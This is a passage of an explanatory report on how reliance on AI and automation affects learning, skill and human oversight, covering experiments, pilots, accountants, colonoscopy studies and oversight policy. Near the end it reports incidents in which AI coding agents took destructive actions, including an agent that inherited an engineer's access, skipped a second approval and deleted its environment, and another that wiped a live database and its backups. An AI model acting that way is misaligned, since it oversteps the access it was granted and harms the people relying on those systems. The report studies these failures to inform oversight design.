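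How people use the AI seems to matter more. About 9 per cent of the AI users in Contractor and Reyes's experiment had it do the work for them. Graders rated these students' first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write without it. Because these students chose to work that way, the comparison is weak evidence by itself. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards working with the AI instead of having it do the work. In four of them, those learners did better on later tests.

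The most important contrary evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2023), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied thousands of customer-service agents as their company gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested chat replies. Agents with the tool resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour. The least skilled gained 36 per cent, while the most skilled gained nothing. New agents who had the tool from the start resolved 2.5 problems per hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

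Agents could have achieved those figures just by copying good suggestions, without learning anything. But those who had been using the tool kept performing better during software outages, when they had to work without it. The benefit was larger for those who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. Under the delegation loop, the heaviest users would have struggled most without the tool.

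The main rollout wasn't randomised. Managers decided who got the tool and when, and agents decided how closely to follow it, so the heaviest users may have differed from the rest in other ways. The agents also kept doing the job themselves, following only about 38 per cent of the suggestions on average and remaining responsible for every reply. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the tool passed on the habits of the best agents to weaker ones. A caseworker could learn from software that drafts decisions for her to examine and change, but not from claims it settles without showing her.

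Sometimes experienced workers are the ones who benefit. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to recognise what was worth copying.

### Trying less hard

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomised trials designed to measure effort separately from ability. Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults for the trials, which lasted about 15 minutes each. Participants practised fraction problems or reading-comprehension questions, some with an AI assistant that already had the correct answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip problems, and because wrong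 answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved unaided: AI group / control group | Difference in standard deviations | Skipped: AI group / control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

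The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could get through by asking the AI for answers. The control group lost 43 of its 163 members, and the AI group only 6 of 191. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues screened everyone with an unaided test before the practice. The AI group still solved fewer problems, but the gap was less than half as large, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

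In all three trials, the difference in problems skipped was about half the difference in problems solved, so skipping could account for up to half of the AI group's shortfall. Some of the wrong answers may also reflect a lack of effort. These adults almost certainly did not forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The control group had also just practised without help, so it was better warmed up.

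In the second trial, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

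Participants' pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so they had little reason to persist. A caseworker deciding whether a family will receive any money next month might well try harder. But people can also put in less effort in paid work. The most skilled agents in *Generative AI at Work* resolved slightly fewer of their customers' problems and received slightly lower satisfaction ratings when they had the AI tool. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that these agents may have been distracted, or may have accepted a suggestion when they could have written a better reply.

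### Losing an old skill

An hour-long session can show that people failed to learn something new or, if the researchers measure effort separately, that they tried less hard. It is too short to show that delegation destroys an established skill. In Tatel and Ackerman's analysis, skills declined by an average of only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a month, even with no practice.

To detect this kind of loss, researchers would need to start with people who were already good at a task and test them without assistance. They would then need to randomly assign some of them to delegate the task for months, and test everyone again with a strong incentive to do well. Testing everyone once more after some retraining would also test Greengrass's prediction about relearning.

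None of the experiments described here did this. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Contractor and Reyes waited a week. They mention a 12-week chess programme, but it compared two ways of delivering AI tips. The customer-service company ran a small randomised pilot with about 50 workers, but the reported results are for work with the tool switched on. A study of doctors who perform colonoscopies concerned experienced professionals, but it was observational.

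Long experiments are difficult partly because the control group has to avoid AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the control group used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent did so despite a stricter warning. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens. Recording screens is feasible for an hour but much harder over a year of ordinary work.

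## What happened in workplaces that relied on automation for years?

Unlike the experiments, workplace studies can examine skilled people who have delegated part of their job to automated systems for months or years. However, these studies seldom have a comparison group or a record of how skilled those people were beforehand. Researchers have looked closely at airline pilots, the accountants at one Northern European firm, and doctors in four Polish clinics.

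### Airline pilots with the computer switched off

On a modern airliner, a flight director calculates the control movements needed and an autopilot makes them. A flight management computer stores the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from one waypoint to the next. Airlines still expect pilots to keep track of the navigation, for instance by comparing a new course with the chart.

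In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines could manage without these aids. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each spent about half a day in a NASA simulator, flying into an airport that was new to most of them. A second pilot working with the researchers did routine jobs on request but gave no advice.

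The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. On the way in to the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 15 per cent of the time without either aid and 8 per cent of the time on autopilot, a difference that could easily be chance. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. There they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flying conditions, but only two in the other.

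Casner and colleagues then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon, which none of them had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment. But they struggled to keep track of the flight. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read off the chart and said aloud. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a mistake of this kind.

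The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instrument readings, then fed the pilots faulty readings. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not investigate. When one altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots never compared it with the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude by following it. When every airspeed reading went wrong, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times before they got the problem under control.

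Bainbridge expected operators to lose their manual control skills. These pilots had mostly kept theirs, but they had trouble knowing where they were, what came next and which instrument to believe. In a 1971 experiment with similar results, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months, and found that their hand-eye skills lasted while their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position declined. This pattern makes it harder to set a rule for delegation, because pilots need the skills that declined both to supervise the computer and to replace it.

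However, Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without the computer, so they cannot show directly that anybody got worse. Skill loss is the most likely explanation for the beacon navigation results, since all 16 pilots remembered getting plenty of practice at it when they learned to fly. The evidence for skill loss is weaker for faulty instruments. Pilots who said they practised such faults in their airline's refresher training did no better than the others, perhaps because the training covers a few familiar failures and never teaches a general skill at diagnosis. Some of these pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults.

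About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 per cent when it was not. Those whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their navigation skills if they use their spare time to follow the flight, and lose them if they don't. If so, two pilots under the same rule could end up with very different skills. But a distractible person might daydream more and fly worse regardless of automation, and we can't tell which explanation is right from 16 pilots and one day of testing.

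Accidents are hard to use as evidence of lost skill because a crew can become confused even if its skills have not atrophied. In slides on why accidents still happen, NASA researchers treat atrophied skills as a separate problem from losing track of the situation and making sense of it too late. They give Asiana flight 214 as an example of the second problem. The simulator results also do not show that automation has made flying more dangerous. That depends on how often the computer fails and how many human errors it prevents, and Casner and colleagues measured neither.

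### The accountants who had to start again

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, followed an accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp. Part of its work was tracking clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery, and writing down their value each year. In the firm's country, the amount written down in the accounts can differ from the amount for tax. These differences accumulate over the years, and if nobody tracks them, it becomes very hard to find where the books went wrong. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

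In 2008 the firm bought a specialised program for this task. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method. The program did the calculations, kept up with changes in tax law and produced a report that looked just like the official form. It could also show how it had reached its figures. To keep some expertise in-house, the firm appointed one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others.

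The program worked extremely well, and the accountants gradually stopped checking it. They were still legally responsible for the reports but sent them to the tax agency without examining them. When the agency had questions, one accountant copied the program's suggested answers into her replies. The accountants rarely opened the explanations. Another recalled that her attention drifted during internal training because the program already contained the rules. The firm encouraged but didn't require outside courses, and it never assessed the accountants' skills.

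In 2015 the managers replaced the program with a general accounting system so that the whole firm would use the same software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, and the managers did not realise how much the accountants depended on the old one. The accountant with the outside training was unhappy with the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask about balance sheets that did not add up. Nobody had been allocating the differences between the two sets of write-downs, because the old program had always done it and some of the accountants hadn't known it was necessary. The firm had to call in consultants from the old program's supplier to trace the errors.

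The accountants who struggled did so for different reasons. Sue, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call her, had 15 years at the firm and had done the work before the program came, so her trouble was deskilling. Amy and Mary had arrived at around the same time as the program. They could handle ordinary cases but had never mastered the difficult ones, so their trouble was partly never-skilling. The tools also caused some of the difficulty. Before 2008 the accountants had used a module in the firm's main system, which was laborious but designed for the purpose, while after 2015 they had to build their own spreadsheets.

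### How the loss fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained these events by adapting "shifting the burden", a diagram from systems analysis. It describes a problem with two remedies, one quick and one slow but lasting. Someone who is always tired, for example, can drink coffee or sleep more, and the coffee makes it easier to keep neglecting sleep. Arrows in the diagram show which things raise or lower which others, and arrows that form a circle make a loop. A balancing loop pushes against a change, while a reinforcing loop makes it grow.

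At AccComp, the problem was how burdensome the task felt. The diagram has four loops.

| Loop | How it runs | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | A burdensome task makes people work attentively. After a delay, this builds skill, and skill makes the task easier. | Balancing |
| Reliance | A burdensome task makes people use the software, which makes the task easier at once. | Balancing |
| Individual skill erosion | People who rely on the software become complacent and work less attentively. Their skill falls, the task becomes harder for them, and they rely on the software more. | Reinforcing |
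| Organisational skill erosion | The software improves the firm's results, so managers see no problem and stop insisting on training. Attention and skill fall, and reliance grows. | Reinforcing |

"Attentively" here means following the calculation, keeping up with the law and checking the result. By the end, the accountants no longer did any of these.

The diagram also includes outside influences. Complicated tax law and clients make the task more burdensome. Strict professional standards can force a firm to keep up its training even when its managers see no need, although they did not do so at AccComp. The more reliable and capable the software is, the more people rely on it. The software's explanations were meant to keep the accountants informed, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conclude that they also reassured them. The accountants trusted the program more because they could look up its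 reasoning, although they rarely did so.

In the two erosion loops, losing skill makes the task harder, but only for a person who has to do it by hand. While the program was running, the accountants felt their work getting easier, and the extra burden reached them all at once in 2015. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, by contrast, people hand over a growing share of their tasks as they fall behind the system. AccComp's program did nearly all of the calculation from the start, and the accountants checked it less over the years. They stopped checking while they still could, and later found that they no longer knew how. The case therefore offers some support for the idea that complacency turns into deskilling if it lasts long enough.

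The study covers only one firm, though. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues held 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at AccComp. Only six of those 13 were accountants who handled fixed assets. The interviews began in November 2016, after the program had gone. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before, during or after its use, so the evidence is mostly what people remembered. The accountants were also asking their managers to bring the automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard their work was without it. The missing allocations and the call to the consultants are more solid evidence because they don't depend on how anybody rated their own ability.

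The researchers came across the loss by accident while interviewing the firm about automation in general, so the case shows that such a loss can happen, but not how often it does. Other firms may have dropped a similar program and coped well enough that nobody wrote about them. The diagram has a related weakness, because Rinta-Kahila and colleagues drew it to fit the events it explains. They later showed it to practising accountants, who found it relevant and easy to understand. Those qualities make it useful for managers, but the accountants' response does not test whether it would predict what happens at another firm.

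### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and the doctor can remove them during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

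AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy. Four Polish clinics introduced one in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it was on some days and off others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how doctors performed without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived and the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors were all veterans, with an average of 27.6 years' experience.

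| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-percentage-point fall in the unassisted rate is unlikely to be due to chance alone (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points), but it is less certain that AI caused it.

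The detection rate with AI is a reason to doubt that lost skill caused the six-point drop. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors and their patients had stayed the same, detection with AI should have risen well above the earlier rate of 28.4 per cent. It was 25.3 per cent, although the difference from the earlier rate was not statistically significant. Perhaps the doctors' own performance had dropped so far that the AI could not make up for it. Or perhaps the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both of the later rates and explained some or all of the six-point drop.

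The patients did change after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics could then take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and a larger share of them were men, which tends to raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma without AI had fallen by 31 per cent. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, so they could only partly adjust for changes in the patients.

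The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women in the group. The drop among the 14 men, from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, could easily be chance. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start fell the most, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

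### Was it deskilling?

Three months is a short time for someone with decades of practice to forget how to spot an adenoma, especially as these doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI. In Tatel and Ackerman's analysis, skills faded slowly even when people stopped using them. If the effect is real, a change in attention seems a more likely cause than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk, who had not expected the result, put it down partly to over-reliance. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on. Doctors who had learned to wait for a mark on the screen might have kept the habit when the AI was off, which would be closer to complacency than to the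 deskilling named in the study's title.

The journal published several letters about the study. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their effort rather than lost ability. With AI checking every frame, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The study can't settle this because it did not measure those other parts of the job and had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

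In another letter in the same exchange, Levartovsky and Kopylov raised the problem of serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas and which the study had not counted. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the decline might be larger if researchers included these lesions, since finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and said the field needed better trials to find out whether the effect was real.

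Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since reported a prospective trial in Norway, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group from before AI to after its removal.

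The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI when Budzyń and colleagues measured them, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The two teams also counted different things. The Polish clinics found as many advanced adenomas as before, so the adenomas they missed were probably less serious and may often have been small. The Norwegian study counted polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so its results would not show a decline in finding smaller ones.

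The Norwegian trial can't rule out a small loss of skill among experienced doctors, whose odds of finding a polyp in the last stage could have been anywhere from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The results for the less experienced group are even harder to interpret. Their examinations in the first and last stages were about 17 months apart on average, and they might have improved over that time without AI. The trial had no comparison group that never used AI, so it cannot show whether AI held them back.

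A longer study from Japan has a design closer to the Polish one. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half of the examination rooms at one hospital and followed results for three years. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved even in the rooms without AI, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. This is reassuring, because a steady loss of skill should have shown up within three years. But the study was not randomised and covered only one hospital, and, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out, the research team included people who had developed the AI system.

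A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found larger adenomas significantly more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If that is right, the problem is how doctors work with the system, not a loss of skill, and the adenoma detection rate, the measure behind the Polish dispute, is a poor guide to whether AI helps patients.

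Results with AI switched on also vary. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where AI raised detection among doctors of every skill level. Pedersen and colleagues cite other research in routine practice that found no benefit. If the American result is typical, the low AI-assisted detection rate in Poland even more strongly suggests that the patients had changed.

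### How long the loss took, who noticed and what came back

None of these cases shows how fast skills declined. By the time of their test, the pilots had averaged about 13,000 hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, but nobody had measured their skills along the way. The accountants' skills could have faded in the first two years of the program or in the last two. If the managers had dropped it in 2010, they might have found that Sue could still do everything. The Polish study compares clear before and after periods, but they are too close together to show whether the decline would have continued, levelled off or reversed.

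The errors at AccComp went unnoticed until outsiders revealed them. The head of the department, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, asked an accountant where some figures came from and was surprised to hear that they came from the program's report. A similar question at any time in the previous seven years would have exposed the problem. In colonoscopy, questioning doctors might not reveal a decline in skill, because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually can't tell, and one doctor's results vary so much by chance that a moderate decline is hard to see. Budzyń and colleagues could look for a decline only because doctors in the trial worked without the AI on certain days, which gave the clinics an unplanned test of unassisted performance.

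Only the accountants' case shows people recovering a skill. They studied old client files, worked backwards from the program's spreadsheets to understand its calculations, and read up on the law. The firm made training compulsory and had them write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after losing the program, the accountants were clearly improving, though Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give no date for a full recovery. The accountants had unusual advantages, since the old files were still readable, the supplier was still in business, and the head of the department could do the work herself. A benefits office whose software supplier had gone bankrupt and whose last experienced caseworker had retired would have to relearn the job without that help.

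## How can human oversight weaken while the rule requiring it stays in force?

Suppose the benefits office lets its software propose refusals but requires a caseworker to approve each one before the letter goes out. Five years later, the rule is still in force and every refusal has a caseworker's name on it. But the caseworkers may have stopped checking the software's proposals, lost the ability to check them, or been replaced by people who never had that ability.

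*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how states should use and control digital systems, describes "nominal oversight", in which a person formally reviews an algorithm's output but lacks the capacity or authority to contest it. The paper argues that this satisfies the form of accountability without its substance. Some offices work this way from the first day, while others start with real review and drift into nominal oversight.

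### How review becomes a formality

As software improves, reviewers find fewer errors in the same amount of time. Suppose a caseworker reviews 40 proposed refusals a day and spends ten minutes on each. She can find an error every 100 minutes on average if a tenth of the refusals are wrong, but only one a week if one in 200 is wrong. Heydari points out that this decline can be enough to make people check less, even with their skills intact.

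Checking less can be reasonable when the software is accurate. If a tenth of the software's refusals are wrong and a caseworker catches nine in ten of those errors, she still lets through one wrong refusal in every hundred. If only one refusal in 200 is wrong, she could approve them all unread and let through half as many errors. But if she stops reading them, she won't notice if the error rate jumps after a change in the law.

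The driver in one fatal car crash had stopped supervising a system that usually worked. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported incidents, describes a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings, and the car drove under a tractor-trailer. He presumably still knew how to drive, so this looks like complacency rather than deskilling.

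Managers may also respond to good results by giving each reviewer more cases. If the caseworker's 40 refusals a day become 200, she has two minutes for each, but the office still complies with its rule. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term "span of control" from research on organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. For AI, it means the number of systems an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. That number depends on the task and on how serious a mistake would be, so an office can't simply copy a ratio from elsewhere.

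Disagreeing with the software takes more work than agreeing. The public-policy researcher Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, mentions arrangements in which staff must justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Managers may have good reasons for this, since careless or prejudiced overrides do harm. But a caseworker with two minutes for each claim has a strong incentive to accept the software's recommendation. She may also expect more blame for a mistake if she overrode the software than if she followed it.

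Finally, experienced caseworkers leave. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, fewer than half of the original caseworkers remain after seven years. Their replacements can review refusals without ever having decided a claim. This is a calculation, and there is little direct evidence on how often skilled reviewers leave because of automation. But ordinary retirement would be enough to remove the skill from the office if it stopped training people to decide claims by hand.

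The office's records may show none of this. If the software errs once in 200 refusals, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent of the refusals, and someone who reads nothing approves 100 per cent. To tell the two reviewers apart, the office could insert deliberate errors and see who catches them. Heydari notes that even this test doesn't separate ability from effort. A caseworker who misses the errors in an ordinary week but finds them when she has time and a good reason to look still has the skill.

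### Green's case against oversight requirements

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they can make matters worse. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Governments rely on human oversight to prevent harm from the algorithms they use.
2. Oversight can do this only if people are able to recognise an algorithm's bad outputs and correct them.
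3. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The requirement therefore leaves the algorithm's faults in place while making it look safe to adopt, and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

The third step has a good deal of support. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as novices. Heydari cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did much better than people alone but, on average, worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This is a problem for any rule that adds a person to improve on the machine. But the results varied considerably by task, so they do not show that oversight fails everywhere.

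Governments could try to improve oversight by giving reviewers more time, better training and clearer explanations, though explanations seem to be a weak remedy. Heydari cites research in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations without making them better at telling good ones from bad. Interfaces that forced people to think before accepting an answer did reduce over-reliance, but they took more effort to use, and an office that automated to save time may not want them.

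Green leaves open the possibility of better oversight, but he would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Some ways of dividing work between people and AI might keep human oversight effective. Heydari describes MASAI, a trial of breast cancer screening in which AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them find suspicious areas. Compared with two radiologists working without AI, this cut the reading workload by 44.3 per cent, with a similar cancer detection rate. The trial tested the radiologists and AI together, so it does not show how well the radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. It also does not show how years of working this way would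 affect their skills.

Another objection is that poor oversight may be better than none. A caseworker who catches one wrong refusal in five still helps the families concerned. Whether the requirement does harm overall depends on what the office would have done without it. The requirement prevents some mistakes if the office would have used the same software anyway, but it may have caused more than it prevents if legislators approved faulty software only because someone promised them a human check. A survey of policies can't show which case is more common, so Green's fourth step is less well supported than his third.

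Engin and colleagues argue that a human must bear responsibility for public decisions even if human judgment is no better than an algorithm's, because only people can be authorised to govern other people and held to account for it. But this doesn't justify review in name only, because a caseworker who cannot contest a refusal is poorly placed to bear responsibility for it. Blaming her would let the people who chose the software avoid responsibility.

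Engin and colleagues also observe that a government fails the public if it declines to use a system that would make people's lives materially better. Green's approval process would delay good systems as well as bad ones, and he would have to show that it prevents enough harm to justify the delay.

Green's argument mainly concerns people who can't do what a policy expects of them. The benefits office may have a different problem, because its promise of human review could be true when legislators approve the software and false six years later. An assessment made only before adoption would miss this. Engin and colleagues argue that rules that fit one division of work between people and machines can stop fitting when the division changes, even if no system or institution has malfunctioned. They therefore treat a system's launch as the start of the government's responsibility for it.

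### Why skill at the task is not enough

An office might try to protect its oversight by testing whether reviewers can still decide claims themselves. Heydari uses a small mathematical model to show why such a test can mislead. In the model, cases come in 25 equally common types, and the AI always gets 20 of them right and the other five wrong. A person starts out able to solve 11 types, including only one of the five the AI gets wrong, and learns more types by working on cases in one of two ways.

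In the first way of working, the person uses the AI's answers and learns only about the types of case it handles correctly. In the second, she tries each case herself before combining her answer with the AI's, and the feedback can also teach her about the types it gets wrong. Heydari stops both kinds of training when the person knows 17 types, which gives an unaided accuracy of 68 per cent. At that point, people who trained with the AI's answers still know only one of the five types it gets wrong, while those who tried the cases first know 2.7 on average.

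Suppose that Anna, at the benefits office, trained in the first way and Tom in the second. Suppose also that each reviews 100 claims, four of each type, and that Tom knows three of the software's failures (the average, rounded up).

| | Anna | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Types they know that the software gets right | 16 | 14 |
| Types they know that the software gets wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Claims decided correctly without the software | 68 | 68 |
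| Software's 20 errors they can correct | 4 | 12 |
| Claims decided correctly after their review | 84 | 92 |

Anna and Tom score the same on an unassisted test, but Tom catches three times as many errors. Heydari also subtracts six correct decisions per hundred for the effort of working through each case independently. That leaves Anna's review worth 78 correct decisions per hundred, less than the 80 the software achieves alone, and Tom's worth 86. An office that counted this effort would keep Tom's review and drop Anna's.

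A third caseworker who knew only the five types of claim that the software gets wrong would score 20 on the unassisted test. She would still be a perfect reviewer if she recognised those claims and left the others alone. Knowing when to trust one's own answer is part of oversight skill. If Anna and Tom always replaced the software's answer with their own, each would reduce the office's correct claims from 80 to 68.

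Changing the software can also change who is good at overseeing it. Heydari replaces some of the types the AI gets wrong with randomly chosen types it used to get right, keeping its accuracy at 80 per cent. Once four of the five types have been replaced, people who trained like Tom have no advantage on average. If all five are replaced, people who trained like Anna become the slightly better reviewers. An upgrade could therefore weaken the office's oversight even if the software made no more errors than before and the caseworkers forgot nothing.

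These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from observing people. Heydari assumes that people using the AI's answers learn nothing about the cases it gets wrong. If they learned as much about those cases as people who tried them first, the difference would disappear. The model also assumes that the correct answer always wins when a person and the AI disagree, which may not hold for a rushed caseworker. Nobody in the model forgets anything, so it describes people failing to learn how to oversee a system, not losing a skill they had.

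### Do people know when they cannot check an answer?

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four mathematics problems, ranging from a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. Participants who used ChatGPT on a problem said whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

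Between the first and last surveys, daily use of AI rose from 52.4 to 95.7 per cent. The researchers report that people remained confident in their solutions but became less confident that they could prove the harder ones correct. On the hardest problem, 47.8 per cent of answers were right, but people's confidence that their answers were right was 34.6 percentage points higher. Their confidence that they could prove those answers was 13.8 points lower than their confidence in the answers themselves.

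Some people accepted answers they did not think they could check. A caseworker who does this is signing a refusal she could not defend to the family. But doubting one's ability to check an answer can also be useful. On this problem, people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely for proofs than for answers. If the office still has someone who can check a claim, a caseworker who knows she can't do it herself can pass it to that colleague.

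The study is weak evidence that using AI erodes oversight skill. Participants volunteered, some dropped out and others joined between surveys, and there was no comparison group without AI. With 23 people in the last survey, one person's answer moves a result by more than four percentage points, and the researchers didn't test for statistical significance. They also measured participants' confidence in checking rather than their ability to do it. Accuracy fell as the problems got harder, but that would happen without AI too.

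### Permissions that outlast their conditions

A rule can also fail because someone's permission to act remains in force after the reasons for it have gone. Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In one kind, which they found in 44 incidents, authority granted for one purpose extended into other activities. They say this happens when nobody renews, narrows or withdraws a permission after the original conditions change.

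Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for example, kept returning stored material from more than 20,000 online code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The material, which Copilot had obtained while the repositories were public, included passwords that programs use to access other systems.

Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems. In December 2025, an engineer assigned an AI coding agent called Kiro to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's special access, which let it bypass the second approval. Amazon had granted that access to suit an engineer's role, but the agent was making the decisions. It deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in, which took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements only after the outage.

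Wang and colleagues list several ways an approval step can fail: an agent can skip it, designers can leave it out for the one operation that matters, an agent can inherit the approver's authority, or people can start approving everything. A system can also act too quickly for a person to review, as Bainbridge warned. In another incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

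We can't estimate how common this failure is from the 44 incidents, because Wang and colleagues could count only cases that became public and were recorded in one of two databases. Oversight failures that drew little attention are probably underrepresented.

Managers at the benefits office gave their software this kind of permission, letting it propose refusals because experienced caseworkers would check them. If those caseworkers leave or stop checking, the reason for the permission is gone, but the software keeps its authority until somebody takes it away. Offices can set computer access to expire on a fixed date, but they seldom have an equally simple way to end a system's authority when its reviewers lose their skills.

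### What European law requires

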